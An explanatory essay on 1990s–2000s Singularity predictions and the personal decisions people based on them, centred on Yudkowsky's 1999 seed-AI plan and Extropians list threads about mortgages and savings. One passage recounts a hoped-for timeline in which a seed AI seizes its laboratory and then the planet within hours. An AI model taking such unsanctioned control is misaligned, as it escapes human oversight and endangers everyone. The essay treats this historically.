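# Life decisions made on earlier singularity predictions, and how they turned out

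## Who expected the Singularity, and by when

In the 1990s and early 2000s, a small circle of programmers, academics and science-fiction readers expected machines to overtake human intelligence within their lifetimes, and some expected it within a few years. They called this the Singularity. A few let that expectation shape what they studied, where they worked, how much they saved or how they looked after their health, and they wrote about it at the time, mostly on public email lists. The earliest dates they predicted have passed, but others run to 2030 and later and can't be judged yet.

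### The ideas and the people

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) set out the version of the idea that later writers started from. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, wrote the essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He argued that technology would soon produce an entity more intelligent than any human, and that this entity would then drive further progress, including the design of still more intelligent successors, at an increasing pace. The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence arrives and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Vinge saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind.

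Vinge took the idea of machines designing better machines from the statistician I. J. Good, who had written of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. By about 2000, adherents of the idea were calling the program that would start the explosion a "seed AI". It would improve its own design, then use the improved design to improve itself again, until it exceeded human intelligence.

In his undated *Singularitarian FAQ*, probably written in the early 2000s, Gordon Worley explained the arithmetic with computer chips. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own and moves onto it. It now thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first redesign takes a year, the following ones take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the infinite series adds up to two years. This works only if each redesign is no harder than the one before, an assumption critics later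 challenged.

Worley defined a Singularitarian as someone who works to bring the Singularity about, not someone who merely expects it. He hoped his readers would "help code the Seed AI rather than die a starving artist in some gutter". He also noted that, for people who held this view, much could wait until after the Singularity, when they could do it better. This amounts to advice about how to live, though he did not present it that way.

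The other technology with large personal consequences was molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects atom by atom. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues argued that such machines are possible because living cells already run on molecular machinery. They added that the engineer Eric Drexler had analysed the likely ways for artificial ones to fail and found no fatal obstacle. If such machines worked, desktop factories could copy themselves in hours and make almost anything, and robots smaller than a cell could repair proteins and DNA. Anyone who believed this was close had reason to doubt that money or ageing would matter for long.

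Most of the discussion took place on the email list of the Extropians, transhumanists who wanted to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Max More and Tom Morrow started the movement's magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. Two graduate students with no money then founded the Extropy Institute, as one of them recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described the members as "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" who wanted every technology as fast as possible and government out of the way. *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan's (1995) cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" and opened with a man describing the body he wanted after moving his mind into a computer.

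Two organisations had close ties to the list. Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute in the 1980s to prepare the public for nanotechnology. The circles overlapped. For example, when Cryonics magazine (1998) ran an interview with Drexler, the editor thanked a Foresight employee for arranging it. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000 as a non-profit that intended to build a seed AI itself.

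### The dates

Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, and the deadline for a prediction of "thirty years from now" moves each time someone repeats it.

Vinge based his window largely on steady improvements in computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. Counted from the workshop, that gives 2002 to 2032, which is very close to Vinge's range. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, which would mean that the computers of the day fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Vinge conceded that if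 the minority was right, the Singularity might never happen. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further gains. Few of the other forecasters said in advance what would show that their predictions had failed.

In their FAQ, Krieger and colleagues reported that the most common guess among Extropians was about 2035. Their supporting calculation assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, and so handles 10¹⁷ bits a second. A 1998 processor handled about 1.9 × 10¹⁰. A firm could buy a hundred computers for the cost of one engineer, which narrows the gap to a factor of about 50,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, closing that gap takes sixteen doublings, or 32 years. This gives 2030, five years before the date the calculation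 was meant to support, and it leaves out the time anyone might need to write the software. For molecular nanotechnology, the FAQ gave "as little as ten years", with a personal guess of 20 to 25.

Worley wrote that every Singularitarian expected the Singularity between the time of writing and about 2030. Those who said it could happen at once believed that the hardware already existed and only the software was missing. The nearest dates predicted for a hard take-off, a sudden jump to superintelligence, were between 2005 and 2010. He said that if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, most Singularitarians would conclude that some catastrophe had prevented it. He allowed for one fallback, a brute-force search through possible programs, which he thought feasible by 2040 at the latest. His 2030 limit is the same as Vinge's, and he referred readers to Vinge's essay, so the two should hardly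 count as independent estimates.

The most useful record for nanotechnology and life extension is a set of forecasts from 1995, which Maxwell Tabarrok reviewed in *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023). Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians gave their best estimates for developments such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. According to one critic's summary of the review, Drexler did worst of the seven. He expected complete molecular assemblers by 2026, along with uploaded minds and the revival of cryonics patients, people preserved at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later repair. None of this exists. But in 1986 he had also expected a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, and the web arrived in time.

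In *Major Technologies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) expected "a major storm" within fifteen years unless somebody got to AI first. He also set target dates for finishing the work himself, but these were plans, so missing one would not mean that a prediction had failed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued for a date around 2045 in a book that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed in *The Singularity Is Far*.

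### The doubters on the same list

Readers of the Extropians list in these years also read the objections. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the argument continued on the list for two weeks in September.

Hanson questioned the doubling story because people make the easiest improvements first, so becoming smarter may get harder as fast as the engineer gets smarter. In the posts that survive from Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he also pointed out that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century with little increase in growth. The programmer Hal Finney answered that computers might still be too small a share of the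 world's total thinking power to affect growth noticeably, but that within a few decades they would be most of it. Hanson granted the premise and estimated that the economy might then double every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough to be what Vinge meant.

He did think large change was possible. In a September 1998 abstract, which he listed on the page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he wrote that the world economy, then doubling every 15 years, might switch within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years.

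More, who co-founded the movement's magazine, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that it would change the world suddenly. He argued that a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so he expected its effects to spread through the economy over years or decades. He was still making this argument in 2025, in the essays "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity", published in *Extropic Thoughts*. For someone deciding whether to finish a degree or pay into a pension, the speed of the change mattered as much as its date. If More was right, a qualification or savings account would probably keep some value for years after the first human-level machine.

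Vinge was less certain than people who quoted him. Asked to rank the possibilities in September 1998, he put a very hard take-off first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, ahead of every gentler version, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their own software. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) presented the Singularity as one scenario among several. At the end of the 1998 debate, Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about the timing but would not elaborate on them or defend them. He said Drexler had also voiced such opinions in private but, as far as Hanson knew, had not argued for them in public. If that was fair, a reader who planned around either man's date was relying on a number with little published argument behind it.

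| Forecaster | Event | Date given | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, quoted by Vinge | Ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" before 2001 | Expired |
| Worley, nearest predictions | Hard take-off | 2005 to 2010 | Expired |
| Krieger and colleagues | Molecular nanotechnology | 10 years, or 20 to 25, apparently from the 1990s | Expired |
| Drexler, 1995 | Assemblers, uploads, revival from cryonics | By 2026 | Expiring, with none achieved |
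| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Worley, latest predictions | Singularity | About 2030 | Open |
| Krieger and colleagues | Near edge of the Singularity | About 2035 | Open |
| Hanson, 1998 | Possible shift to much faster growth | Within about 50 years | Open |

### How to judge an old decision

If the predicted date has passed without a Singularity, the forecast was wrong, but the people who acted on it were not necessarily foolish. If the date is still in the future, not every decision based on the forecast is justified.

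Judging a decision based on a forecast requires knowing what the person believed at the time, and how firmly. The sources offer little evidence of how confident people were, because most of these forecasters gave years without probabilities. Vinge's "I'll be surprised" might mean a one in ten chance of being wrong, or one in three. If a person gains G by acting on the forecast when the event comes on time, and loses L when it does not, acting is worthwhile on average only when pG > (1 − p)L, where p is the probability that it comes on time. That means p must exceed L/(G + L). If the loss would equal the gain, the person needs better than even odds. If the loss would be four times the gain, the threshold is 80%, and nothing in Vinge's essay would give a careful reader 80% confidence in any particular year.

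A decision belongs in this record only if the person said that the forecast was a reason for it. Many people on the list expected the Singularity and also left jobs, stayed single or spent what they earned, but people who don't expect a Singularity do these things too. Statements made at the time carry more weight than memories from twenty years later, when everyone knows which dates failed.

Judging a decision also means comparing the outcome with the life the person would otherwise have led, which nobody can observe. Someone who left school for AI research but disliked school anyway may have given up very little, while someone who turned down a secure career gave up a good deal, even if the research went well. It also matters whether the person could change course. A dropout can enrol again at thirty, but missed savings are harder to make up because years of interest are lost too, and some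 medical choices cannot be reversed.

On its own, how a decision turned out is the weakest evidence of whether it was a good one. A household that buys fire insurance and never has a fire loses the premiums, but few people would call the insurance a mistake. A reckless bet can also win. The better test is whether the decision made sense given what the person could have known. By the autumn of 1998, that included Hanson's objections and Vinge's own view that the second most likely outcome was that nothing would happen.

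Vinge's predicted range ran from 2005 to 2030, so a 35-year-old who believed him in 2000 had to plan for a Singularity in five years and for one in thirty, when he or she would be 65 and might well need a pension. Even if the Singularity arrives in 2029, as Vinge's prediction allows, anyone who stopped earning in 2001 because of it will have had to cover 28 years of living expenses.

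## Leaving school to build a superintelligence by 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not attend high school or college, and in 2000, at age 20, he helped found a non-profit to build the first superintelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) dismissed school mathematics as "dull pap", mentioned a "pseudotraumatic childhood" and wrote that he had lived with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven. These remarks only partly support the idea that he gave up school because he thought the Singularity was near, since he did not give a forecast as his reason in any of them.

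He did, however, give a reason for his choice of career. He wrote of the future he described in the plan: "I intend to spend my life making it real."

### His first job was not AI

In December 1996, when Yudkowsky was 17, a member of the Extropians list complained that the idea of the Singularity could lead to cultishness and passivity. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replied that he was hardly idle. He wrote that his job was to concentrate on practical, short-term things, such as intelligence enhancement (making living people smarter). He ranked this first, ahead of nanotechnology, faster computers and AI. He put AI last because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything so complex.

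He thought that people with enhanced minds would solve everything else, so he saw no point in discussing life after they arrived, and he disliked any talk of events later than 2010. As evidence, he described a small program that he had spent days writing while his abilities were impaired, then fixed and improved in about fifteen minutes once they had recovered. He asked readers to imagine that difference multiplied a few hundred times. The comparison could not show how hard it would be to make anyone smarter.

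Within three years he had reversed the order and made AI the main project. In 1996 he had thought enhancement might take two years if people did it properly. But in *The Plan to Singularity* he expected the first people with brains modified in childhood to start contributing in about 2030, which was too late for his purposes.

In April 1999, Yudkowsky started an email list for people who wanted to act. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) repeated three complaints about the Extropians list: too little talk about what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to do anything. He approved every member himself, and applicants had to offer time, brains, influence or money. He thought the movement had more brains than money, so he was willing to lower the bar for any millionaire with a vague interest. The charter allowed only brief mentions of philosophy, ethics, morality,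 and whether a given future was desirable in principle. Members had to take longer discussions of these topics to the Extropians list. Within two years, Yudkowsky was writing about what a superintelligence would value.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky dated the idea for the plan to the early hours of 28 April 1999. He had already published a description of a seed AI, and he now saw how a programming language he was designing could lead to one. He worked backwards from the seed AI to the tools that people would need to build it.

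Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first. To see which technologies could be ready in time, he estimated when each would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015 and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He initially put even odds on its arrival by 2012, then moved that date to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI to take until about 2020, and copying human minds into computers until about 2040.

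He set the target date by subtracting ten years from when he expected AI to arrive otherwise. He thought it had to come that much sooner, and that money and talent could speed it up more easily than the alternatives. He preferred 2005 because nanotechnology might come sooner than expected, and he also proposed survival stations in space in case it did.

Yudkowsky gave probabilities for his nanotechnology estimate, so it can be checked. Molecular nanotechnology did not arrive by 2020, so the outcome fell outside his 95% range. One miss is not enough to show that his ranges were generally too narrow, but the whole deadline depended on this estimate.

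In the same appendix, Yudkowsky explained that to choose between actions, he would multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, add up the results and take the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to a nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while the other has chances of 20% and 45%. If every other future has a value of zero, the second action is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. He admitted that he had never done such calculations and relied on rough comparisons.

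Still, this reasoning explains how Yudkowsky could commit his life to a date he did not consider the most likely one. His decision depended on how far his work could shift the odds, and in which direction, whereas a decision to spend one's savings because the Singularity is near depends on how likely it is to come on time.

#### The steps

The plan was to build ordinary software first. Flare, a new programming language, would store programs and data in a single format that other programs could easily read, annotate and change. Aicore would be a general AI framework. Programmers would add a module for a subject such as chess or cash flow, and the framework would supply planning, causal analysis and other general skills. Both projects would be open-source so that volunteers could do much of the work.

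Yudkowsky considered Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, the only real attempt at an artificial mind, and he wanted the first version of Aicore to match or exceed it. Aicore would help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply, and he hoped that an industry would grow around it and pay for better versions. He did not plan to sell it as a replacement for human experts, a promise that had often embarrassed the field.

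Later versions would share over the internet what they had learned. The next step would be a "self-optimizing compiler", a program that understood code well enough to translate and improve any software, including itself. Finally, a research team at a new Singularity Institute would use these tools to build Elisson, the seed AI, and run it on a rented supercomputer if the institute's own machines were too slow. Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it. It would then need between a few hours and a couple of weeks to develop molecular nanotechnology, using a small laboratory in the institute's basement.

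In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined the last day hour by hour. The seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008 and begins to redesign itself at 9 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later it takes control of the laboratory, and by 2 p.m. the Singularity has reached the whole planet. He called this his "hoped-for timeline", so it is not a prediction.

#### The schedule and the money

The plan's timetable was much vaguer than its list of steps. Yudkowsky hoped to release the first version of Flare within six months to a year and to have Aicore doing something impressive within two or three years. He did not expect many users for four years, which, he conceded, made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". He hoped to fit the hardest work, which included the self-optimizing compiler, the AI industry and the seed AI itself, into the remaining six years. He drew up no schedule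 for that work because he expected to have to revise any schedule completely.

At the time, Flare consisted of only about half a megabyte of private notes, and Aicore was an idea that he thought would take at least a month to turn into a design. He estimated that $100,000 would be enough to start and that $300,000 would fund the project for three years, with one developer working on Flare and himself on Aicore. An effort large enough to beat nanotechnology might need $100 million to $1 billion, or more. Without funding, he wrote, he would soon have to cut his own work on the project to "very part-time".

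He did not expect the people involved to ruin themselves for it. He disliked projects that depended on willpower and 16-hour days, because they burn people out and have no slack when something goes wrong. He thought the leading contributors would end up on company boards and everyone involved would become "reasonably rich". In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he accepted that activism might mean waiting for something to do, for many people and for the time being.

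The technical plan failed, and nobody built Elisson. Yudkowsky was right that programming would be a natural market for AI. But he planned to have people design the parts of the mind by hand, and he was sure that a mind would not come from "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". That phrase roughly describes the language models that now write software, which learn from enormous amounts of text using a fairly simple training method and a great deal of computing power.

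### A target date is not a forecast

Even then, people confused Yudkowsky's target dates with his forecasts. In January 2002, a correspondent who had thought Yudkowsky predicted a hard take-off for 2006 searched the archives and found that a year earlier Yudkowsky had put the Singularity between 2008 and 2025. In *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) said he did not remember that prediction and gave his current one as 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely.

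Yudkowsky later explained that he had reached this range by starting with his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outwards until an earlier or later date no longer seemed very likely. The writer Kevin Kelly listed him under 2005 in a compilation of Singularity predictions. That was the earliest year in the range and the preferred target date, but not his central estimate.

| When he wrote it | Date given | What the date was |
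|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | Hoped-for start of the seed AI |
| 1999 to 2001 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target for finishing the project |
| 1999 to 2001 | About 2020 | Forecast for AI at the current rate of progress |
| January 2001, according to the correspondent | 2008 to 2025 | Forecast of the Singularity |
| About 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Forecast for his own team's AI |
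| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Forecast of the Singularity |

In one early message, Yudkowsky denied projecting a date. He said he *wanted* the Singularity in 2005 and thought he would have a reasonable chance of achieving it if someone gave him $100 million a year. That is about a thousand times the yearly budget he hoped would keep the first two projects going, so the failure to finish in 2005 is only weak evidence about whether he misjudged what the full sum could achieve.

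This defence does not cover Yudkowsky's guess, from about 2001, that his own team's AI would probably overtake human intelligence in 2008 or 2010. He called it only a guess and said it depended heavily on funding, but it was still a prediction, and it was very close to the target date. Working every day towards a date may influence a person's forecast. There is no proof that this happened to Yudkowsky, but he estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 without any special effort, so he must have expected a small, poorly funded group to make an enormous difference.

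The forecast of 2005 to 2020 was wrong. The 2020 figure for progress without intervention was also wrong, though it may turn out to be closer than the others. Yudkowsky's later views were less precise. One reader, who wasn't certain of the year, recalled that Yudkowsky divided his planning about equally between a Singularity before 2040 and one after it.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue Yudkowsky published about two decades after the plan, makes a good argument against such dates. In it, he tells a fictional Hans Moravec, who had predicted strong AI for about 2010, that guessing one relevant fact correctly rarely gives the answer, because the answer also depends on several others. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's own 2010 target, since he would have needed to be right about how minds work, money, volunteers and the software industry.

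### From building the AI to stopping it

The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. Brian and Sabine Atkins, who founded it with Yudkowsky, provided its early money. Yudkowsky had not wanted to be a founder, and in the plan he had asked for someone with more drive and charisma to run the institute so that he could work on the AI.

By April 2001 he had declared much of the plan obsolete. A private team would now design the seed AI in three stages, without open-source volunteers and perhaps without an AI industry to support it. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might need fewer resources than he had supposed. He kept the old plan as a fallback.

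A more important change concerned the AI's goals. The original plan included precautions, and later versions of Aicore would have had a goal system with almost all the safeguards he wanted for a real AI. But when he imagined the final stage, he worried mostly that the institute's board might lose its nerve just before the launch, or insist on "unworkable Asimov Laws", the fixed rules that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. He wanted the engineers to be free to leave and take the code with them.

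In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky recalled that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be supremely ethical. He wrote that "Friendly AI", his name for AI designed to be benevolent, had made things "a bit more complicated". He still thought his earlier view was probably true, but he no longer knew whether a human would recognize such ethics as kindness or love.

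He was much harsher in the autobiographical essays he published in 2008. He wrote that his younger self had assumed any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it, so the moral course was to build one as fast as possible. By then he believed that such a machine would pursue whatever goals its design happened to give it, and that he might have destroyed the world if he had been able to build one.

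This was a worse mistake than getting the date wrong. Under his own theory of choice, an action is good if it makes better futures more likely. If his later view is correct, the plan would have made them less likely, and meeting the 2010 target would have been far worse than missing it. Few decisions based on Singularity forecasts carried this kind of risk. Neglecting a pension, for example, mostly harms the person who does it and their family.

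For a time, the institute still planned to build an AI. *Yudkowsky (2005)*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on an anonymous blog, gave the institute's aim as developing a theory of Friendly AI and then implementing it as software. By 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it was doing mathematical research on how to make advanced AI safe. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The institute now campaigns for this halt too.

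The institute began with a plan to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and 25 years later it was trying to stop everyone from building one. It survived because its leaders were willing to abandon the original project. It also helped make the dangers of AI a subject that other people study. But in 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose, and by that standard the institute has not achieved the purpose it later adopted.

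His career is easier to defend than his forecast. He had no qualifications to fall back on and worked for a small non-profit without a retirement plan, but he spent his working life on a subject that hardly existed when he started, and its importance did not depend on the Singularity arriving by 2010. However, he had set out to build AI, and he became known for writing about it instead. His success is also weak evidence that others should follow him, because people who skipped college for a similar cause and achieved little are much less likely to have left a record.

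### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that these old errors should count considerably against Yudkowsky's present warnings. He cited an early essay in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and hoped that the Singularity would come first. Garfinkel saw a pattern of dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions at each stage of Yudkowsky's career, with no clear sign that he had learned from them. He found Yudkowsky's early belief that a new technology would probably kill everyone within about a decade strikingly similar to what Yudkowsky now says about AI. He concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers.

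Garfinkel had warned readers that the examples were cherry-picked. He later said he had used the ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists, and conceded that he should have defended his main conclusion more fully or presented the post more modestly. The cherry-picking is a real weakness because readers can't tell from a selection of errors how often someone is wrong, and it might be possible to make a similar list for many people who have written as much.

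Another critic objected that the 2001 passage about AI in 2008 or 2010 was not a confident prediction, since Yudkowsky had called it a guess. The objection is fair for that passage, but not for his nanotechnology prediction, where he gave a 95% range that turned out to be wrong.

A researcher who thought the post badly unfair replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, while people who never make large claims have no large mistakes to answer for. The researcher argued that a thinker like Yudkowsky is mainly useful for showing others which ideas to take seriously, and that the field's strong move in his direction over the previous decade was better evidence than anything in the post. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original and had probably had a very positive effect on the world overall. But he insisted that being original is different from giving accurate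 probabilities, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

Garfinkel has the stronger argument here, at least for people making decisions about their own lives. Someone can learn from Yudkowsky that superintelligence is worth worrying about and still need a reliable date and probability before leaving university or spending all their savings. Yudkowsky's early record gives little reason to rely on him for either estimate.

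The simplest defence of Yudkowsky is that he was very young, and some readers compared the old predictions to a foolish school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people in their late teens and early twenties decide that a technology will soon kill everyone, found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. Yudkowsky has asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. That is a good reason not to attribute the old opinions to him now, but a weaker answer to a complaint about his habits of judgment, which can outlast the opinions they produced. His request also does not cover the forecast of 2005 to 2020, which he posted on 22 January 2002.

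## Mortgages, marriage and savings on the Extropians list, 2001 and 2002

Few people on the Extropians list were trying to build a superintelligence. The others had to decide how much to borrow, whether to train for a profession and how much to save for old age. In May 2001, and again in April 2002, a member asked what the Singularity meant for decisions like these.

### The 125% mortgage

The May 2001 question came out of a discussion that began with *Phase transitions and Singularities* (Finney, 2001), which compared the Singularity to a solid melting or a liquid turning into gas. The next day François-René Rideau, a programmer, complained that some predictions on the list sounded like those of Christian sects announcing the end of the world. Anders Sandberg, another member, agreed, and was irritated that this way of thinking led people to ask when the Singularity would come instead of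 what their options were. Two weeks earlier, Sandberg had asked for more talk about present problems that did not end with "The singularity will make it irrelevant".

Curt Adams, a self-described sceptic about an imminent Singularity, wanted to know whether anyone was acting on the belief that one was coming. He asked for examples of actions that would be "irrational or unusual" for someone who did not expect a Singularity soon. His own suggestions were taking out a 125% mortgage, since the borrower might never need to repay it, and refusing professional training intended mainly to raise one's income.

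A 125% mortgage is a loan for a quarter more than the house is worth. On a $200,000 house, the buyer borrows $250,000 and has $50,000 left to spend. Payments start at once, so even someone who expects money to stop mattering before the debt is due doesn't get the extra $50,000 for nothing. At 8% interest over 30 years, it adds about $367 to the monthly payment. The borrower will have paid the full $50,000 in a little more than eleven years, which for a loan taken out in May 2001 means the autumn of 2012. The borrower does well only if the Singularity comes long before then, so even a person who firmly expects it by 2030 has little reason to take the loan. Refusing training makes sense for a wider range of dates, because a law or medical degree takes years of fees and lost wages before it raises the person's income.

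Rideau, whose reply preserves Adams's question, did not mention having done anything of the kind himself. He saw only a faint possibility of the Singularity in his lifetime, some decades away. A Jehovah's Witness had told him that the end of the world was near, and he described a loan he would like to offer a Witness. The interest would be high, but nothing would be due until long after the latest date on which the borrower expected the world to end. Both sides should like these terms, since the lender expects a large repayment that the borrower expects never to make. Rideau foresaw that the borrower might think the deal dishonest or a form of gambling, or might be unable or unwilling to pay when the time came, and that a court might cancel the contract as a fraud.

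Rideau's loan tests belief better than the mortgage because the borrower pays nothing before the predicted date. The interest rate would also show how confident the borrower was, since someone who gave the world a one in three chance of continuing would refuse a rate that a more certain believer would accept.

No one is known to have answered Adams directly, though a reply may survive elsewhere in the list's archive. In the same discussion, Samantha Atkins (not one of the Atkinses who helped found the Singularity Institute) wrote that people should prepare for "literally the end of the world as we know it", but she did not mention changing her own work or finances. In January, a new member had asked whether many Extropians restricted their calories or had signed up for cryonics to improve their chances of seeing the Singularity. Spike Jones answered that he had followed a mild version of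 the diet for 23 years, had not yet signed up for cryonics and thought he had about a 60% chance. He had started the diet about fifteen years before Vinge's essay, and he did not give the Singularity as his reason.

The lack of answers to Adams is only weak evidence that nobody had borrowed or refused training because of the Singularity, since anyone who had might not have wanted to tell a sceptic on a public list. Mortgages came up in February 2001, but only in a joke by Yudkowsky, who wrote that the first sign of the Singularity would be refinancing your house and getting "a thirty-second mortgage".

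### Whether a salary could buy immortality

On 22 April 2002, Dan Fabulich posted *Immortality and Personal Finance* (Fabulich, 2002), asking the list how to set his savings goals. He was 22, had no family to support and was starting to think about investing a significant part of his income. Most books on retirement told him to begin with the lowest income and the highest risk he could accept, given how hard he was willing to work. He found this difficult because he did not know whether his money might help researchers achieve immortality within his lifetime. He hated laboratory work, so he had always imagined contributing by looking for good ideas and funding them.

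He considered two extreme cases. If he were certain that working as hard as possible for immortality would achieve it, and that doing any less would not, he would earn as much as he could, take as little leisure as possible and rest afterwards. Economists call this a "corner solution", because the best choice is at the limit of what is possible. If he were certain to die whatever he did, he would invest and retire in the ordinary way.

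Fabulich could not be certain either way. He thought he could live happily on a fairly low income, which would normally be a reason not to work too hard. If he worked as hard as possible and immortality never came, he would have made his life much less happy for nothing. If he took things easy and wasted his one chance at immortality, he would die. In a later message, he wrote that his father had died of heart failure earlier that year and that he wanted to prevent such deaths. He found the thought of losing the only chance of survival for himself and the people he loved "quite haunting".

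Near the end of his first post, Fabulich suggested that his efforts might not matter and that he might only have to survive until 2067, when he would be about 87. In that case, he wrote, "maybe I could go design computer games or do metaphysics for a living", which he called useless but fun. But if immortality research needed a billionaire, he would have to leave his job for one that paid far more and that he would enjoy less.

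His choice therefore depended on the chance that immortality would arrive in his lifetime without his help, and on how much his money could raise that chance. A high chance without his help might be a reason to save less for old age, but not to give more to research. Fabulich noted that the list had debated the likelihood of immortality many times, and he thought the most sober answer was "I have no idea". He was asking about his own influence, which he considered even harder to estimate.

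The person Adams had in mind borrows and relaxes because they expect the Singularity to come anyway. Fabulich was considering working harder and spending less because it might not come without his help. If the forecast failed, Adams's borrower would be in debt, while Fabulich might have a high salary, and savings too if he had not given the money away.

#### The first replies

Mike Linksvayer replied within hours that Fabulich's contribution "probably matters not at all". He thought money could matter if Fabulich gave a massive sum, or if he found a promising path to immortality that nobody else was likely to fund. To give that much, in his view, Fabulich would first have to become extremely rich, which probably wouldn't happen even if it were his only goal. Linksvayer was also very sceptical that anyone could know they had found such a path.

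Linksvayer added that he had not reached Fabulich's stage until he was 26, and that at 32 he was "currently un-saving", followed by an unhappy face. He gave no reason and did not mention the Singularity, so this is not a case of someone failing to save because of a forecast.

Brian Williams gave more conventional advice. He recommended a book on personal finance and suggested that Fabulich build substantial savings before thinking about giving some away. Meanwhile, Fabulich could afford to join an organisation whose ideas he supported, such as the Extropy Institute. This would delay any large gift but let him learn more about the research before paying for it.

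Chris Arkenberg, who was sceptical of life extension, was one of the few people in the discussion who described their own retirement plans. Another member forwarded his reply from a different email list. He was 31 and paid into two American retirement accounts, a 401(k) and a Roth IRA, although he was not sure he would live long enough to use the money. He had doubts because in the previous two years he had seen a man of 50 and a woman of 48 die within months of their diagnoses, not because of superintelligence.

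Robert Bradbury, who wanted to found companies that would make life-extending treatments widely available, took the opposite view from Linksvayer. He wrote that Fabulich's contribution probably mattered "to the extent of" the roughly 150,000 people who died each day from causes associated with ageing. That was close to the number who died each day from all causes, so he overstated the toll of ageing. More importantly, the figure measures the size of the problem, and Fabulich had asked what his money could do about it. On Bradbury's figures, gifts that brought a complete cure forward by one day would save about 150,000 lives, while gifts that brought it forward by one second would save one or two, and he gave no reason to expect the larger effect.

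### Sixty thousand lives

Yudkowsky (2002), who was also 22, replied on 23 April that the answer depended on whose welfare Fabulich cared about. A purely selfish person, he wrote, should sign up for cryonics in any case, and should spend all their money on their own survival if they had no influence on the future. Someone who cared about everybody should count their own life as one six-billionth of what was at stake. Yudkowsky was fairly sure that he could affect the Singularity by more than that fraction if he worked on it directly. He argued that well-directed individual efforts could still have a substantial effect because few people were paying attention.

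Fabulich thought this missed his question, because he was not sure that either his own survival or the Singularity was achievable. He contrasted "fatalists", who believe that every human generation will die and so try to be happy in the few decades they have, with Singularitarians, who expect far more time and can put happiness off. He suspected that this hope would itself make Singularitarians happier, so they could give up more pleasure without becoming miserable and unproductive. But if the fatalists were right, Singularitarians would have worked harder than other people for nothing and put off happiness they would never have.

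He concluded that if he had only a slim chance of influencing the Singularity, he should plan like a fatalist. That way he would be prepared if it did not come, and it would be wonderful if it did. He expected to end up mixing the two approaches, but he wanted to know which should dominate.

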